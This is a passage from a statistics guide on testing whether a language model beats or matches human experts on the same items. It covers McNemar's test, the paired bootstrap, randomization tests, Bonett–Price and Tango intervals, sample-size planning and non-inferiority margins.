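| Only model right | Only experts right | Standard error of gain | 95% interval for gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 5 | 1.3 points | 2.4 to 7.6 points |
| 75 | 55 | 2.8 points | −0.6 to 10.6 points |

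The first result is strong evidence that the model is better, and the second is inconclusive. You cannot tell from the separate intervals which one occurred.

Intervals that don't overlap are evidence of a difference, because the standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors. On the 89 untied pitches, the simple intervals are 52.9% to 73.0% for the ensemble and 31.3% to 51.8% for the experts' vote, so they narrowly avoid overlapping. Readers still need the interval for the gain itself to see how large the difference might be.

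### Scores that don't fit in a 2×2 table

Accuracy can hide a failure to use some of the possible answers. A model that called every management pitch "strong" would be right 25% of the time, the same as random guessing. Macro-F1 is often used to detect this. For each tier, precision is the share of pitches the model placed in the tier that belong there, and recall is the share of pitches belonging in the tier that the model placed there. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and macro-F1 is the average of F1 over the tiers. The model that always answers "strong" would have a macro-F1 of 0.10, compared with about 0.25 for random guessing.

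Some real models come close to this. Gong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier and had a macro-F1 of 0.145, compared with 0.404 for the experts' majority vote.

The paired bootstrap can compare two macro-F1 scores, which McNemar's test can't do because the effect of one answer on macro-F1 depends on all the other answers. Each draw copies a pitch's correct tier along with the model's answer and the experts' answer, and each resample gives a new macro-F1 for both sides. The difference between the two scores replaces the accuracy gain.

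Partial credit is simpler. A researcher might give half a point for a tier next to the correct one. Each item then has a difference between −1 and 1, and the gain is still an average. If $d_i$ is the difference on item $i$ and $\bar d$ is the average difference, the bootstrap standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{boot}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar d)^2}.$$

The earlier formula is the special case in which every difference is 1, 0 or −1. The standard error doesn't require simulation, though software can still run one to get percentiles.

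The same formula applies when the human baseline is an average of several experts. If the model and two of three experts are right on an item, the difference is a third. In the management study, averaging would also make it possible to include the 31 pitches that Gong and colleagues left out of the majority vote. A pitch with one vote each for exceptional, strong and fair has no winner, but its experts still have an average score. The model would then be compared with the average expert instead of the majority vote. Neither method determines which baseline is right, and a researcher shouldn't switch to majority voting just to make McNemar's test usable.

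Averages over a model's repeated answers raise the same issue. Gong and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in its high-reasoning mode eight times on each of 1,520 pitches from eight fields, and compared its average accuracy with that of the same model without reasoning. Reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, with a paired bootstrap interval from −2.3 to 0.0. A paired t-test, which tests whether an average difference is zero, gave a p-value of 0.047. When they reduced the eight answers to a majority vote, they could use McNemar's test, which gave a p-value of 0.012. The two p-values differ partly because averaging and voting are different ways of using the model.

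### The paired randomization test

A third method gets a p-value by swapping scores instead of redrawing items. Suppose there were no difference between the model and the experts, so that it was arbitrary which of the two scores on an item belonged to which side. The test goes through the items, tosses a coin for each, and exchanges the two scores if it lands heads. It then recalculates the gain and repeats the process many times. If $k$ of $R$ such rounds produce a gain at least as large as the real one in either direction, the p-value is

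$$p = \frac{k+1}{R+1}.$$

The added 1 counts the real data as one of the possible arrangements, so the p-value can never be exactly zero.

No shift is necessary, since random swaps favor neither side and the resulting gains center on zero. For right/wrong scores, a swap matters only on a discordant item, where it turns a win for one side into a win for the other. The 45 discordant pitches therefore again behave like tosses of a fair coin, which makes the randomization test the exact conditional version of McNemar's test. It is just as conservative, and its p-value approaches 0.0066 as the number of rounds grows.

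The randomization test is more useful for scores that McNemar's test can't handle, such as fractional scores and macro-F1. *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (2022) is about calculating the test's p-values exactly, so simulation isn't always necessary. The choice between randomization and the bootstrap may not change the conclusion. *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (2018) used the 2012 bootstrap to compare machine learning systems and reports similar results with randomization.

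One drawback of swapping is that it assumes the two scores on an item are interchangeable, not just equal on average. The average of three experts can be a third or two thirds, while a model's single answer scores 0 or 1, so the scores aren't strictly interchangeable even if their averages are equal. This matters little for an average over many independent items, but it can matter in small samples or for a measure like macro-F1. The test also doesn't directly provide a confidence interval.

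### Three human evaluators and 18 models

*MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) used both methods together. Its test has 2,415 items about short stories in which a character holds a belief and then sees, hears or otherwise senses something new. One task is to decide whether the character should change the belief, and another is to choose what the character should believe afterwards. The human baseline came from three computer science graduate students, so it represents careful readers more than professional experts. The paper compared this baseline with 18 language models on both tasks, for a total of 36 comparisons.

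For these comparisons, the human score on each item was the average of the three evaluators' scores. The intervals came from 10,000 bootstrap resamples, each applied to both the humans and the model. Each resample consisted of whole stories with all their items, because items about the same story are related. For macro-F1, the list of answer categories stayed fixed across resamples, since otherwise a resample that omitted a rare category would average over fewer categories.

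For p-values, they ran 99,999 randomizations, swapping the human and model scores for a whole story at once. They then applied the Holm correction, which makes the cut-off stricter to allow for the number of comparisons. The smallest possible p-value was 1 in 100,000, which the correction multiplies by 36 to give 0.00036. With only 9,999 randomizations, the smallest corrected p-value would have been 0.0036, so the paper couldn't have reported any result as below 0.001.

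The humans did better in all 36 comparisons, each with a corrected p-value below 0.001. The closest model on the first task was MiniMax-M2.5, which scored 86.1% against the humans' 93.8%, a gap of 7.7 points with an interval from 6.1 to 9.4. On the second task, the closest was Kimi-K2-Thinking, 18.3 points behind, with an interval from 15.9 to 20.7. With gaps this large, the intervals are more useful than the p-values. The intervals describe how the gaps would vary with other stories, but they don't cover variation between evaluators.

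The choice of baseline had a small effect. In their main results, Chan and colleagues scored the evaluators by majority vote, which reached 94.3% on the first task. With that baseline, MiniMax-M2.5 was 8.2 points behind instead of 7.7.

### Choosing between the methods

The choice of test usually depends on the type of score. For example, *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) uses McNemar's test for classifying sentiment, where each answer is right or wrong, and the paired bootstrap for parsing, where the distribution of the usual measures is unknown. For labeling parts of speech, where each sentence has its own accuracy, it uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences in accuracy by size.

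For a comparison between a model and human experts, the sensible options are these:

| Score on each item | For a p-value | For an interval |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong on both sides | McNemar's test, mid-p version | Tango's interval, or the simple formula |
| Partial credit or an average of experts | Randomization test or shifted bootstrap | Paired bootstrap |
| None, as with macro-F1 | Shifted bootstrap or randomization test | Paired bootstrap |

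With right/wrong scores, the bootstrap adds little. A formula gives its standard error without resampling, its p-value is slightly too small, and its results vary slightly between runs. McNemar's test has none of these problems, and Fagerland and colleagues have measured its error rates in thousands of scenarios. A bootstrap interval for the gain is acceptable when there are many discordant items, and convenient for researchers who already have the software set up for other measures.

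Using the bootstrap for every result in a paper keeps the procedure consistent, which has some merit when accuracy and macro-F1 appear side by side, or when the analysis must resample groups of related items, or experts as well as items. But for independent right/wrong items, McNemar's test is easier to check, because a reader needs only two counts and a spreadsheet, while reproducing a bootstrap p-value exactly requires the code and the random seed.

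Many researchers combine the two, using McNemar's test for p-values and the bootstrap for intervals, as Lai and Huang do. The p-value and the interval can then conflict in borderline cases. In one of their figures, Gong and colleagues tell readers to judge significance by the stated test, not by whether the interval crosses zero. Researchers should choose such a rule before they see the results, just as they should with the version of McNemar's test.

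## What happens when the two sides differ on only a few items?

Suppose a model and an expert answer the same 100 items and differ on only four. The model is right on all four, so its accuracy is 4 percentage points higher. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.125, which is not close to significant. The 95% percentile interval from the bootstrap runs from 1 to 8 points, which suggests that the model is better. Both calculations are correct, but four discordant items are very little evidence, and the bootstrap interval doesn't reflect that.

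### The smallest split that can be significant

If the two sides are equally accurate, each discordant item is like the toss of a fair coin. The most lopsided result that $m$ discordant items can give is $m$ to 0, and its two-sided exact p-value is

$$p = 2 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^m.$$

With five discordant items, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.0625 even if the model wins them all, so the test can't reach 0.05 with five or fewer. With six, a 6–0 split has a p-value of 0.031, but a 5–1 split has one of 0.22. To reach 0.05 when the expert wins some items, the model needs at least 8 wins against 1, 10 against 2, or 12 against 3. At the stricter cut-off of 0.0125 that Gong and colleagues used, the model needs at least eight discordant items even if it wins them all.

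Because the total number of items doesn't affect the p-value, adding items helps only if some of the new ones are discordant.

A model can gain an item only where the experts got it wrong, so the minimum of six discordant items means the experts must make at least six errors before any model can do significantly better on the exact test. Even a perfect model can't do significantly better than experts who score 95% or more on 100 items, or 75% or more on 20 items.

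### Where few discordant items are likely

One common reason the two sides differ on only a few items is that both score near the maximum. In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 language models engineering problems, including 20 solvable ones about steel beams. Seven of the models solved 19 or 20 of these, so no two of the seven can have differed on more than two items. Opus 5.5 solved all 20 and GPT-6-Sol solved 16, so they differed on four items, all in Opus 5.5's favor. Even that lead of 20 percentage points has an exact p-value of 0.125. The arithmetic would be the same if one side were a human expert.

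The two sides may also differ on only a few items because the experts answered only a few. Experts are expensive, so researchers may ask them to answer only a sample of a larger test. About half of the management pitches were discordant, so a sample of 12 would contain about six discordant pitches. In the lung ultrasound study, the model and the radiologists mostly agreed, so a sample would need about 30 lesions to contain six discordant ones.

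Breaking a large test into categories can have the same effect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a benchmark of around 300 difficult mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. No result in a category that small could be significant on the exact test.

### Four lopsided splits

The table below shows results for 100 items when every discordant item favors the model. The number of items in a resample that only the model answers correctly follows a binomial distribution, so the bootstrap percentiles can be calculated without simulation.

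| Split | Asymptotic p | Exact p | Mid-p | 95% bootstrap interval (points) | Resamples with no discordant item |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3–0 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0 to 7 | 4.8% |
| 4–0 | 0.046 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 1 to 8 | 1.7% |
| 5–0 | 0.025 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 1 to 10 | 0.6% |
| 6–0 | 0.014 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 2 to 11 | 0.2% |

When all the items on which the two sides differ favor the same side, the asymptotic test first gives a significant result at 4–0, the mid-p test at 5–0 and the exact test at 6–0. The bootstrap interval first excludes zero at 4–0, so it is as lenient as the asymptotic test.

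### Why the bootstrap excludes zero

The bootstrap can only redraw items already in the data. With a 4–0 split, it draws from 4 items that only the model got right and 96 concordant ones. No resample can contain an item that only the expert got right, so none can show the expert ahead. The lower end of the interval therefore can't fall below zero at any confidence level.

The resampled difference is also unlikely to be zero, because that requires a resample with none of the four items that only the model got right. The probability of this is $0.96^{100}$, or about 1.7%. A 95% interval cuts off the lowest 2.5% of resamples, which includes all of these, so its lower end is above zero.

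A sample may contain no expert-only items even when the population has some. If the expert alone would be right on 3% of the items in the population, a sample of 100 would contain none of them about 5% of the time, and the bootstrap would then treat that 3% as zero.

When the model wins all $m$ items on which the two sides differ, the share of bootstrap resamples containing none of those items is close to $e^{-m}$, where $e$ is about 2.718. The probability that a fair coin gives $m$ heads in a row is $2^{-m}$, which shrinks much more slowly as $m$ grows. The bootstrap share estimates how often a new sample would include none of the model's wins, while the coin probability is the chance that an equally good expert would lose all $m$ items.

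Other ways of using the same resamples give different results. The basic interval, 0 to 7 points, includes zero. The shortcut p-value, which doubles the share of resamples at or below zero, is 0.034, but the shifted p-value is 0.064. When a result's significance depends on such choices, more resamples won't help.

The extreme case is a test with no discordant items. Every resample then has a gain of zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0, as though it were certain that the two sides were equally accurate. Bowyer and colleagues found a similar problem with intervals for a single model's accuracy on a 15-question mathematics competition, where some of the bootstrap intervals had zero width.

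### Are 25 discordant items necessary?

Many guides advise against the asymptotic (chi-squared) test when there are few discordant items, but they disagree about how few is too few. A common threshold is 25. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, a paper on labeling research articles by topic, switches to the mid-p test below 20. Romano, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Interval Estimation for the Difference between Correlated Proportions*, give a threshold of 10.

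Simulations by Fagerland and colleagues cast doubt on the threshold of 25 discordant items. In their scenarios with 10 to 30 items, which would rarely produce that many discordant ones, the asymptotic test's type I error rate averaged 3.5%, while the exact test, which the rule recommends in such cases, averaged 0.9%.

However, these error rates are averages over samples with different numbers of discordant items. With three or fewer, the asymptotic test can't reject the null hypothesis. With exactly four, it rejects at 4–0 and 0–4. A fair coin would produce one of these splits one time in eight, so the test's error rate is 12.5%. That rate, rather than the average, applies to someone who observes a 4–0 split, so they have good reason to distrust the asymptotic p-value of 0.046.

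The rule of thumb addresses a real problem, but its threshold is too high and the exact test is a poor remedy. The mid-p test avoids the worst case because it never rejects with only four discordant items, though with exactly five its error rate is 6.25%, above the nominal 5%.

### Intervals that allow for empty cells

The simple interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gain, also fails when there are few discordant items. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, calculated how often ten types of interval contain the true gain. The calculations covered 9,100 combinations of sample size and cell probabilities, with 10 to 100 items. The simple 95% interval contained the true gain only 85% of the time on average, and less than 0.1% of the time in the worst case. The worst case occurs when discordant items are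 so rare that most samples contain none. The interval is then 0 to 0, which misses even a very small true gain.

Turning the exact test into an interval doesn't solve the problem. The usual method finds a range for the model's share of the discordant items, then converts it into a gain by treating the observed proportion of discordant items as the true one. For the 4–0 split this gives −0.8 to 4.0 points. The upper limit equals the observed gain, so the interval rules out any larger gain. In Newcombe's calculations, this interval's average coverage was 78%, even lower than the simple interval's.

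A better solution is to add two imaginary items, one that only the model gets right and one that only the expert gets right. Bonett and Price (2012), in *Adjusted Wald Confidence Interval for a Difference of Binomial Proportions*, proposed this adjustment and found that it performs as well as the best available methods. The formula, which also appears in contingencytables' *The Wald confidence interval for the difference between paired probabilities* (2024), part of the documentation for an R package, starts with two adjusted proportions:

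$$\tilde p_b = \frac{b+1}{n+2}, \qquad \tilde p_c = \frac{c+1}{n+2}.$$

The 95% interval is then

$$\tilde p_b - \tilde p_c \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tilde p_b + \tilde p_c - (\tilde p_b - \tilde p_c)^2}{n+2}}.$$

For a 4–0 split in 100 items, the adjusted proportions are 5/102 and 1/102. Their difference is 3.9 points with a standard error of 2.4, so the interval runs from −0.7 to 8.6 points. It includes zero because the formula no longer assigns the empty cell a probability of zero. With no discordant items at all, the interval would be −2.7 to 2.7 points, which is much more believable than 0 to 0.

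Tango's interval, introduced earlier, and the one Newcombe recommends for easy calculation are also worth considering. The latter combines separate intervals for each side's accuracy, allowing for the correlation between the two sides. Its coverage averaged 96.7% and never fell below 90.3%. Unlike the other intervals here, it requires the full 2×2 table, because it depends on how the concordant items divide between those both sides got right and those both got wrong.

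| Interval for a 4–0 split in 100 items | Lower limit (points) | Upper limit (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simple | 0.2 | 7.8 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Tango | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| Newcombe (80 items both right, 16 both wrong) | −0.6 | 9.1 |
| Bonett–Price | −0.7 | 8.6 |

Tango's interval excludes zero because it always agrees with the asymptotic McNemar test, which is significant when the discordant items split 4–0. Tango's interval has a more realistic upper limit than the simple interval, but it is not the best choice for deciding whether so few discordant items show a difference.

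Romano and colleagues compared the simple, Bonett–Price and Tango intervals in 405 simulated conditions, with 100,000 samples in each. With 10 items, average coverage was 89% for the simple interval, 97% for Bonett–Price and 95% for Tango. With 50 or more, all three averaged between 94% and 96%. The simple interval did much worse in Newcombe's results, where its average coverage was below 90% even with 50 to 100 items. The likely reason is that Newcombe included many cases with almost no discordant items, while the correlation between the two sides never exceeded 0.4 in Romano's simulations, which would usually leave plenty of discordant items. A test of 50 items can therefore be large enough for the simple interval or far too small, depending on how often the two sides differ.

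The Bonett–Price interval seems the best default when discordant items are scarce, since you can compute it from only three numbers with a calculator. Always using it would do no harm. For the 89 management pitches, it gives 6.8 to 35.0 points, the same as Tango's interval to one decimal place.

The Bonett–Price interval doesn't always agree with the mid-p test. For a 5–0 split in 100 items, the mid-p value is 0.031, but the interval just includes zero, running from −0.1 to 9.9 points. In other cases the two agree with each other and not with the exact test. Fagerland and colleagues reanalyzed a study of 21 children tested for oversensitive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children developed the condition and one lost it. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039. The Bonett–Price interval from contingencytables runs from an increase of 1.3 points to one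 of 50.8. It excludes zero, but with only eight discordant cases, the size of the increase remains very uncertain.

### Bayesian intervals for small tests

Bowyer and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using the simple interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The simple interval relies on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in their title), which says that the average of many independent observations approximately follows a normal distribution. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 datasets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 items for each type of comparison and measured coverage. For a single model's accuracy on 100 items, the simple 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also had poor coverage.

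For paired comparisons, they drew two true accuracies at random from 0% to 100% and simulated answers that were usually positively correlated, as they would be if both sides found the same items hard. All the non-Bayesian methods they tested fell well short of the intended coverage in small datasets. They recommend a Bayesian interval instead. They start with a prior, which is how plausible each possible pair of accuracies is before seeing the data, then update it using the 2×2 table and report the middle 95% of the result. Like Bonett and Price's imaginary items, the prior keeps an empty cell from counting as proof that an outcome can't happen.

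The comparison somewhat favors the Bayesian method, because the simulations drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the method used as its prior. A Bayesian interval has the right average coverage by construction when its prior is correct. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the simple paired interval. The two methods had very similar coverage when the two true accuracies were equal, and the Bayesian advantage appeared as the accuracies moved apart. The paired experiment didn't include the Newcombe, Tango or Bonett–Price intervals, so it gives no reason to prefer a Bayesian interval to these.

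An unpaired Bayesian interval is a poor choice when the two sides agree on nearly every item, though Bowyer and colleagues suggest it as a reasonable alternative that is easier to program. Suppose the model scores 84 and the expert 80 on 100 items, and they differ on only four items, all in the model's favor. The unpaired interval runs from about −7 to 15 points, more than twice the width of the Bonett–Price interval, because its calculation doesn't use the agreement on the other 96 items.

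Bayesian methods can give the probability that the model is really better, which a p-value can't. A simplified version needs no software. Suppose that before we see the data, every value for the model's long-run share of the discordant items is equally plausible. After a 4–0 split in the model's favor, the probability that the expert is really better is $(1/2)^5$, or about 3%. Doubling this gives 0.0625, which is the mid-p value. With this prior, the same relationship holds for any uneven split.

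This probability depends heavily on the prior when there are only four discordant items. Someone who expected the model and the expert to be about equally good might start with a prior equivalent to having seen five discordant items go each way. After the same 4–0 split, they would still see a 15% probability that the expert is better.

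## How many items are needed, and can a test show that a model matches experts?

To estimate how many items they need before collecting any answers, researchers must choose the size of gain they want to detect and guess what share of the items will be discordant. The same calculation shows that a test with too few items can miss a real difference, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that a model matches the experts. Showing a match requires a different test, in which researchers fix in advance the margin within which a difference still counts as a match.

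### From a gain to a number of items

In a test of $n$ items, the observed accuracy gain varies around the model's true gain $\delta$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{(\pi-\delta^2)/n}$, where $\pi$ is the probability that an item is discordant. McNemar's test uses $\sqrt{\pi/n}$ instead, because it assumes a true gain of zero. At the 0.05 level, the asymptotic version is significant in the model's favor when the observed gain exceeds $1.96\sqrt{\pi/n}$.

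For 80% power, the observed gain must exceed that threshold in 80% of samples. A normally distributed quantity is above a point 0.842 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time, so the threshold should be that far below the true gain:

$$\delta - 0.842\sqrt{\frac{\pi-\delta^2}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{n}}.$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\pi} + 0.842\sqrt{\pi-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

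Suppose 20% of items are discordant, about the same as in the lung ultrasound study. To detect a 5-point gain, a test needs 626 items. About 125 of them would be discordant, and on average they would split 78 to 47. The observed gain would have to exceed 3.5 points to be significant. A 10-point gain needs only 155 items, of which about 31 would be discordant, with an average split of 23 to 8. Doubling the gain cuts the number of items to about a quarter, while doubling the discordant share roughly doubles it:

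| True gain | 10% discordant | 20% discordant | 50% discordant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 points | 312 | 626 | 1,568 |
| 10 points | 77 | 155 | 391 |
| 20 points | impossible | 37 | 96 |

The entries of 77 and 37 are rough, because the normal approximation is poor when only seven or eight items are discordant.

The formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives slightly lower figures, 621 and 150, for the two worked cases because it uses the smaller standard error in both places.

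These numbers are for the asymptotic test. The mid-p test needs at most three more pairs in the cases that Fagerland and colleagues tabulate. Repeating the derivation with the continuity correction shows that it requires about $2/\delta$ more items. That is 8 more for a 25-point gain, in line with Fagerland's results, and about 40 more for a 5-point gain. The exact conditional test needs nearly as many extra items.

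### Where the two inputs come from

The gain in the formula should be the smallest that would matter in practice. If a hospital would adopt a model for a 5-point gain, it needs enough items to detect 5 points, even if it hopes for 15.

The discordant share is harder to guess, but the two accuracies limit it. If the experts score 80% and the model 85%, the share must be at least 5%, and it can be at most 35%, when the two sides never get the same item wrong. If their errors are independent, it is 0.85 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80, or 29%. The actual share is usually lower because the two sides find some of the same items hard, so 29% is a sensible planning figure when nothing better is available. At that share, detecting the 5-point gain takes 909 items.

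A pilot study estimates the share of discordant items more directly, but only roughly. If 6 of 30 pilot items are discordant, the 95% interval for the true share is about 10% to 37%. Detecting a 10-point gain could then take from 77 to about 290 items.

Comparisons between two models are easier to plan because how often they agree on the validation set, which developers use while building a model, can predict how often they will agree on the test set. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) looked at every pair of models submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, and found a correlation of 0.99 between the two agreement rates. Comparable validation results are rarely available for human experts.

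Card and colleagues also recommend estimating power by simulation, which works for any test and any kind of score. The researcher assumes a gain and a discordant share, simulates thousands of datasets, and runs the planned test on each. The estimated power is the proportion of datasets that show a significant difference in the assumed direction. Simulation is more reliable than the formula for small samples.

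The supply of experts often determines how many items a test can include. Gong and colleagues used 200 pitches in each of seven other fields but only 120 in management, because they couldn't recruit more experts. About half of the untied management pitches were discordant, so detecting a 5-point gain would take about 1,568 untied pitches. With 3.2 ratings per pitch and eight pitches per editor, that would require more than 600 editors.

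### When pairing saves items

Pairing makes a comparison more precise only if the model and the experts tend to get the same items right. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the relationship:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_M^2 + \text{SE}_E^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_M\,\text{SE}_E},$$

where $\text{SE}_M$ and $\text{SE}_E$ are the standard errors of the model's and the experts' accuracies, and $r$ is the correlation between their scores on the same items. When the two standard errors are about equal, pairing reduces the number of items needed by roughly the fraction $r$. If the experts score 80%, the model 85%, and 20% of items are discordant, the correlation is 0.32. A paired test then needs 626 items, while an unpaired test would need about 906 for each side.

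For right/wrong scores, the correlation comes straight from the 2×2 table. For the management pitches it is

$$r = \frac{24 \times 20 - 32 \times 13}{\sqrt{56 \times 33 \times 37 \times 52}} \approx 0.03.$$

This is why the paired standard error, 7.2 points, is barely smaller than the unpaired 7.3. Pairing improved precision about as much as adding three pitches would have. In the lung ultrasound study, where the correlation is 0.41, it improved precision about as much as adding 70% more lesions.

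Noise in the experts' vote may partly explain the low correlation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* divides each score into a part that depends on the item and a random remainder, and only the first part can be correlated between the model and the experts. About three experts voted on each pitch, so the result depended partly on who they were. A steadier vote might have shown whether the model and the experts find the same pitches hard.

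The correlation can be negative if the model tends to do well on the items where the experts do badly. The paired standard error is then larger than the unpaired one, but it is still the correct one.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* also suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example where detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. That number should be 727, because the calculation uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference, while the example's assumptions (scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5) give 1/12. The advice is still reasonable because right/wrong scores vary more than the example's scores. With 20% of items discordant, detecting a 3-point gain takes about 1,740 questions.

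### Tests that were too small

In 2020, Card and colleagues showed how common low power was in language research. For each test in GLUE, a popular collection of language-understanding tests, they estimated the smallest improvement over the best existing model that could be detected with 80% power. On the three smallest tests, the average improvement that papers claimed was well below this. One of them, WNLI, had 147 items, and the best model scored 94.5%, which leaves eight errors. The smallest detectable improvement was 5.26 points, so a new model would have had to correct nearly all eight. The average claimed improvement was 1.72 points.

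Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set, so Card and colleagues estimated the power of each past comparison from the size of the other reported improvements and how often similar models agreed. Only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power by this estimate. These comparisons were between models, which are easy to run on more items, and a comparison with experts is likely to have fewer items.

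Low power also inflates the gains that reach significance. With 45 discordant management pitches, the narrowest significant split on the mid-p test is 30 to 15, a gain of 16.9 points. If the ensemble's true gain were 10 points, a test of 89 management pitches would have only about 26% power, and any significant gain with 45 discordant pitches would be at least 69% too large. Card and colleagues give this as a reason to be skeptical of significant improvements on small tests. The observed gain of 21.3 points could be such an overestimate, which is another reason to pay attention to the lower part of its interval.

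A newer test comes with its own estimate of what it can detect. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *PolyRoute*, collected 322 customer support messages in 12 languages, each of which a system must send to one of three departments. They use a cut-off of 0.01 and approximate the smallest difference detectable with 80% power as

$$3.42\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{n}}.$$

Pairs of the five best fine-tuned systems differ on 3.6% of the messages on average, so the smallest detectable difference between them is about 3.6 points. The usual cut-off of 0.05 would lower this limit to about 3.0 points, but the largest actual gap is 2.8 points, so 322 messages are too few to rank these systems.

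Splitting the test by language makes this much worse. With 26 messages and 25% of them discordant, the formula gives about 34 points. The gain can't exceed the discordant share, which is 25 points here, so the test can't reliably detect any difference between two such systems. Khan and Kumar K S therefore don't rank systems by language.

### No significant difference is not a match

Khan and Kumar K S describe four systems as "statistically tied" with the best one. This means only that the test didn't separate them from it, which doesn't show that the systems are equally good. The largest gap between any two systems that the test failed to separate was 4.7 points.

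Researchers can make the same mistake when a model scores close to experts. In the lung ultrasound study, the model was 4.2 points less accurate than the radiologists, with an asymptotic p-value of about 0.09. It would be a mistake to report that the model "performed comparably to radiologists, with no significant difference", because the 95% interval for the gain runs from −9.1 to 0.6 points. The data are therefore compatible with the model making nine more errors than the radiologists per 100 lesions.

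A non-significant difference doesn't show that a model matches experts, because the test may be too small to detect a difference. With five discordant items, the exact test can't reach significance however they split, so every model would pass if non-significance counted as a match.

Calculating the power from the observed gain doesn't help either, and Card and colleagues advise against it. The confidence interval is more informative than this "observed power", which is only the p-value in another form. A result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 always has an observed power of about 50%, and a less significant result has less.

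### Testing for non-inferiority

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the model's accuracy is lower than the baseline's by at least a margin $\Delta$, which the researchers fix in advance. Rejecting this hypothesis is evidence that any shortfall is smaller than $\Delta$. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\text{observed gain} + \Delta}{\text{SE}},$$

and the usual standard is $z > 1.96$, a one-sided test at the 0.025 level. With the simple standard error, this is the same as requiring the lower end of the simple 95% interval to be above $-\Delta$.

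The coin-toss version of McNemar's test does not work here, because if the model is truly 5 points worse, the discordant items favor the experts, to a degree that depends on how many discordant items there are. The total number of items also matters, since a 5-point shortfall is a deficit of 5 items out of 100 or 50 out of 1,000.

Suppose researchers had set a margin of 5 points for the lung ultrasound comparison. The standard error is 2.48 points, so $z = (-4.23 + 5)/2.48 = 0.31$, with a one-sided p-value of 0.38. The model would fail the test, which is consistent with the interval's lower limit of −9.1 points being below −5. With a margin of 10 points, $z$ would be 2.33 and the p-value 0.01, so the model would pass. Because the conclusion depends on the margin, the test is not valid if researchers choose the margin after seeing the interval.

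The table applies a 5-point margin to the lung and management results and to two invented tests of 1,000 items.

| Comparison | Only model right | Only experts right | Gain and 95% interval (points) | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Lung lesions | 27 | 41 | −4.2 (−9.1 to 0.6) | No | No |
| Invented test A | 60 | 55 | 0.5 (−1.6 to 2.6) | No | Yes |
| Invented test B | 40 | 65 | −2.5 (−4.5 to −0.5) | Yes, model worse | Yes |
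| Management pitches | 32 | 13 | 21.3 (7.3 to 35.4) | Yes, model better | Yes |

Neither the lung comparison nor test A shows a significant difference, but only test A is evidence that the model is nearly as good as the experts or better. In test B, the model is both significantly worse and non-inferior, because the test is precise enough to show that the shortfall is between 0 and 5 points.

The choice of interval also matters here when few items are discordant. If a test of 20 items has no discordant items, the simple interval is 0 to 0, which would make the model non-inferior at any margin. The Bonett–Price interval is −12.6 to 12.6 points, which doesn't rule out a 10-point shortfall. When more items are discordant, another option is Tango's interval, which Toshiro Tango proposed in a 1998 paper about equivalence tests for paired proportions.

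### How many items a match requires

If the model and the experts are equally accurate, the number of items that gives a non-inferiority test 80% power is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.842)^2\,\pi}{\Delta^2}.$$

With 20% of items discordant, showing that a model is at most 5 points worse than experts takes about 628 items, and a 10-point margin takes about 157. Showing that a model is 5 or 10 points better takes almost the same number of items. The 331 lung lesions were only about half the number needed for a 5-point margin.

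The number of items needed depends heavily on the assumption that the model and the experts are equally accurate. If the model is really 2 points better, it is 7 points above the margin, and about 320 items are enough. If it is 2 points worse, it is only 3 points above the margin, and the test needs about 1,740 items.

Equivalence is a stricter claim than non-inferiority because the model must be neither worse nor better than the experts by the margin $\Delta$ or more. The standard method runs two one-sided tests, one against each limit. With each at the 0.05 level, the model passes if the 90% interval for the gain lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. In invented test A, this interval runs from −1.3 to 2.3 points, so the model passes with a 5-point margin. If 20% of items are discordant and the true accuracies are equal, a test with that margin needs about 686 items for 80% power.

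For most comparisons with experts, non-inferiority is the more useful claim, since few people would object to a model that is more accurate than the experts. Equivalence matters when scores must stay comparable, such as when an exam board replaces human graders with a model. The board might not want the new grades to be more accurate than last year's if that changes who passes.

### Choosing a margin

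How much accuracy is acceptable to lose depends on the consequences of the errors and on what the model offers in return, such as speed or a lower price. Statistics can't determine this. A 3-point loss might be acceptable in sorting customer messages but not in screening for cancer.

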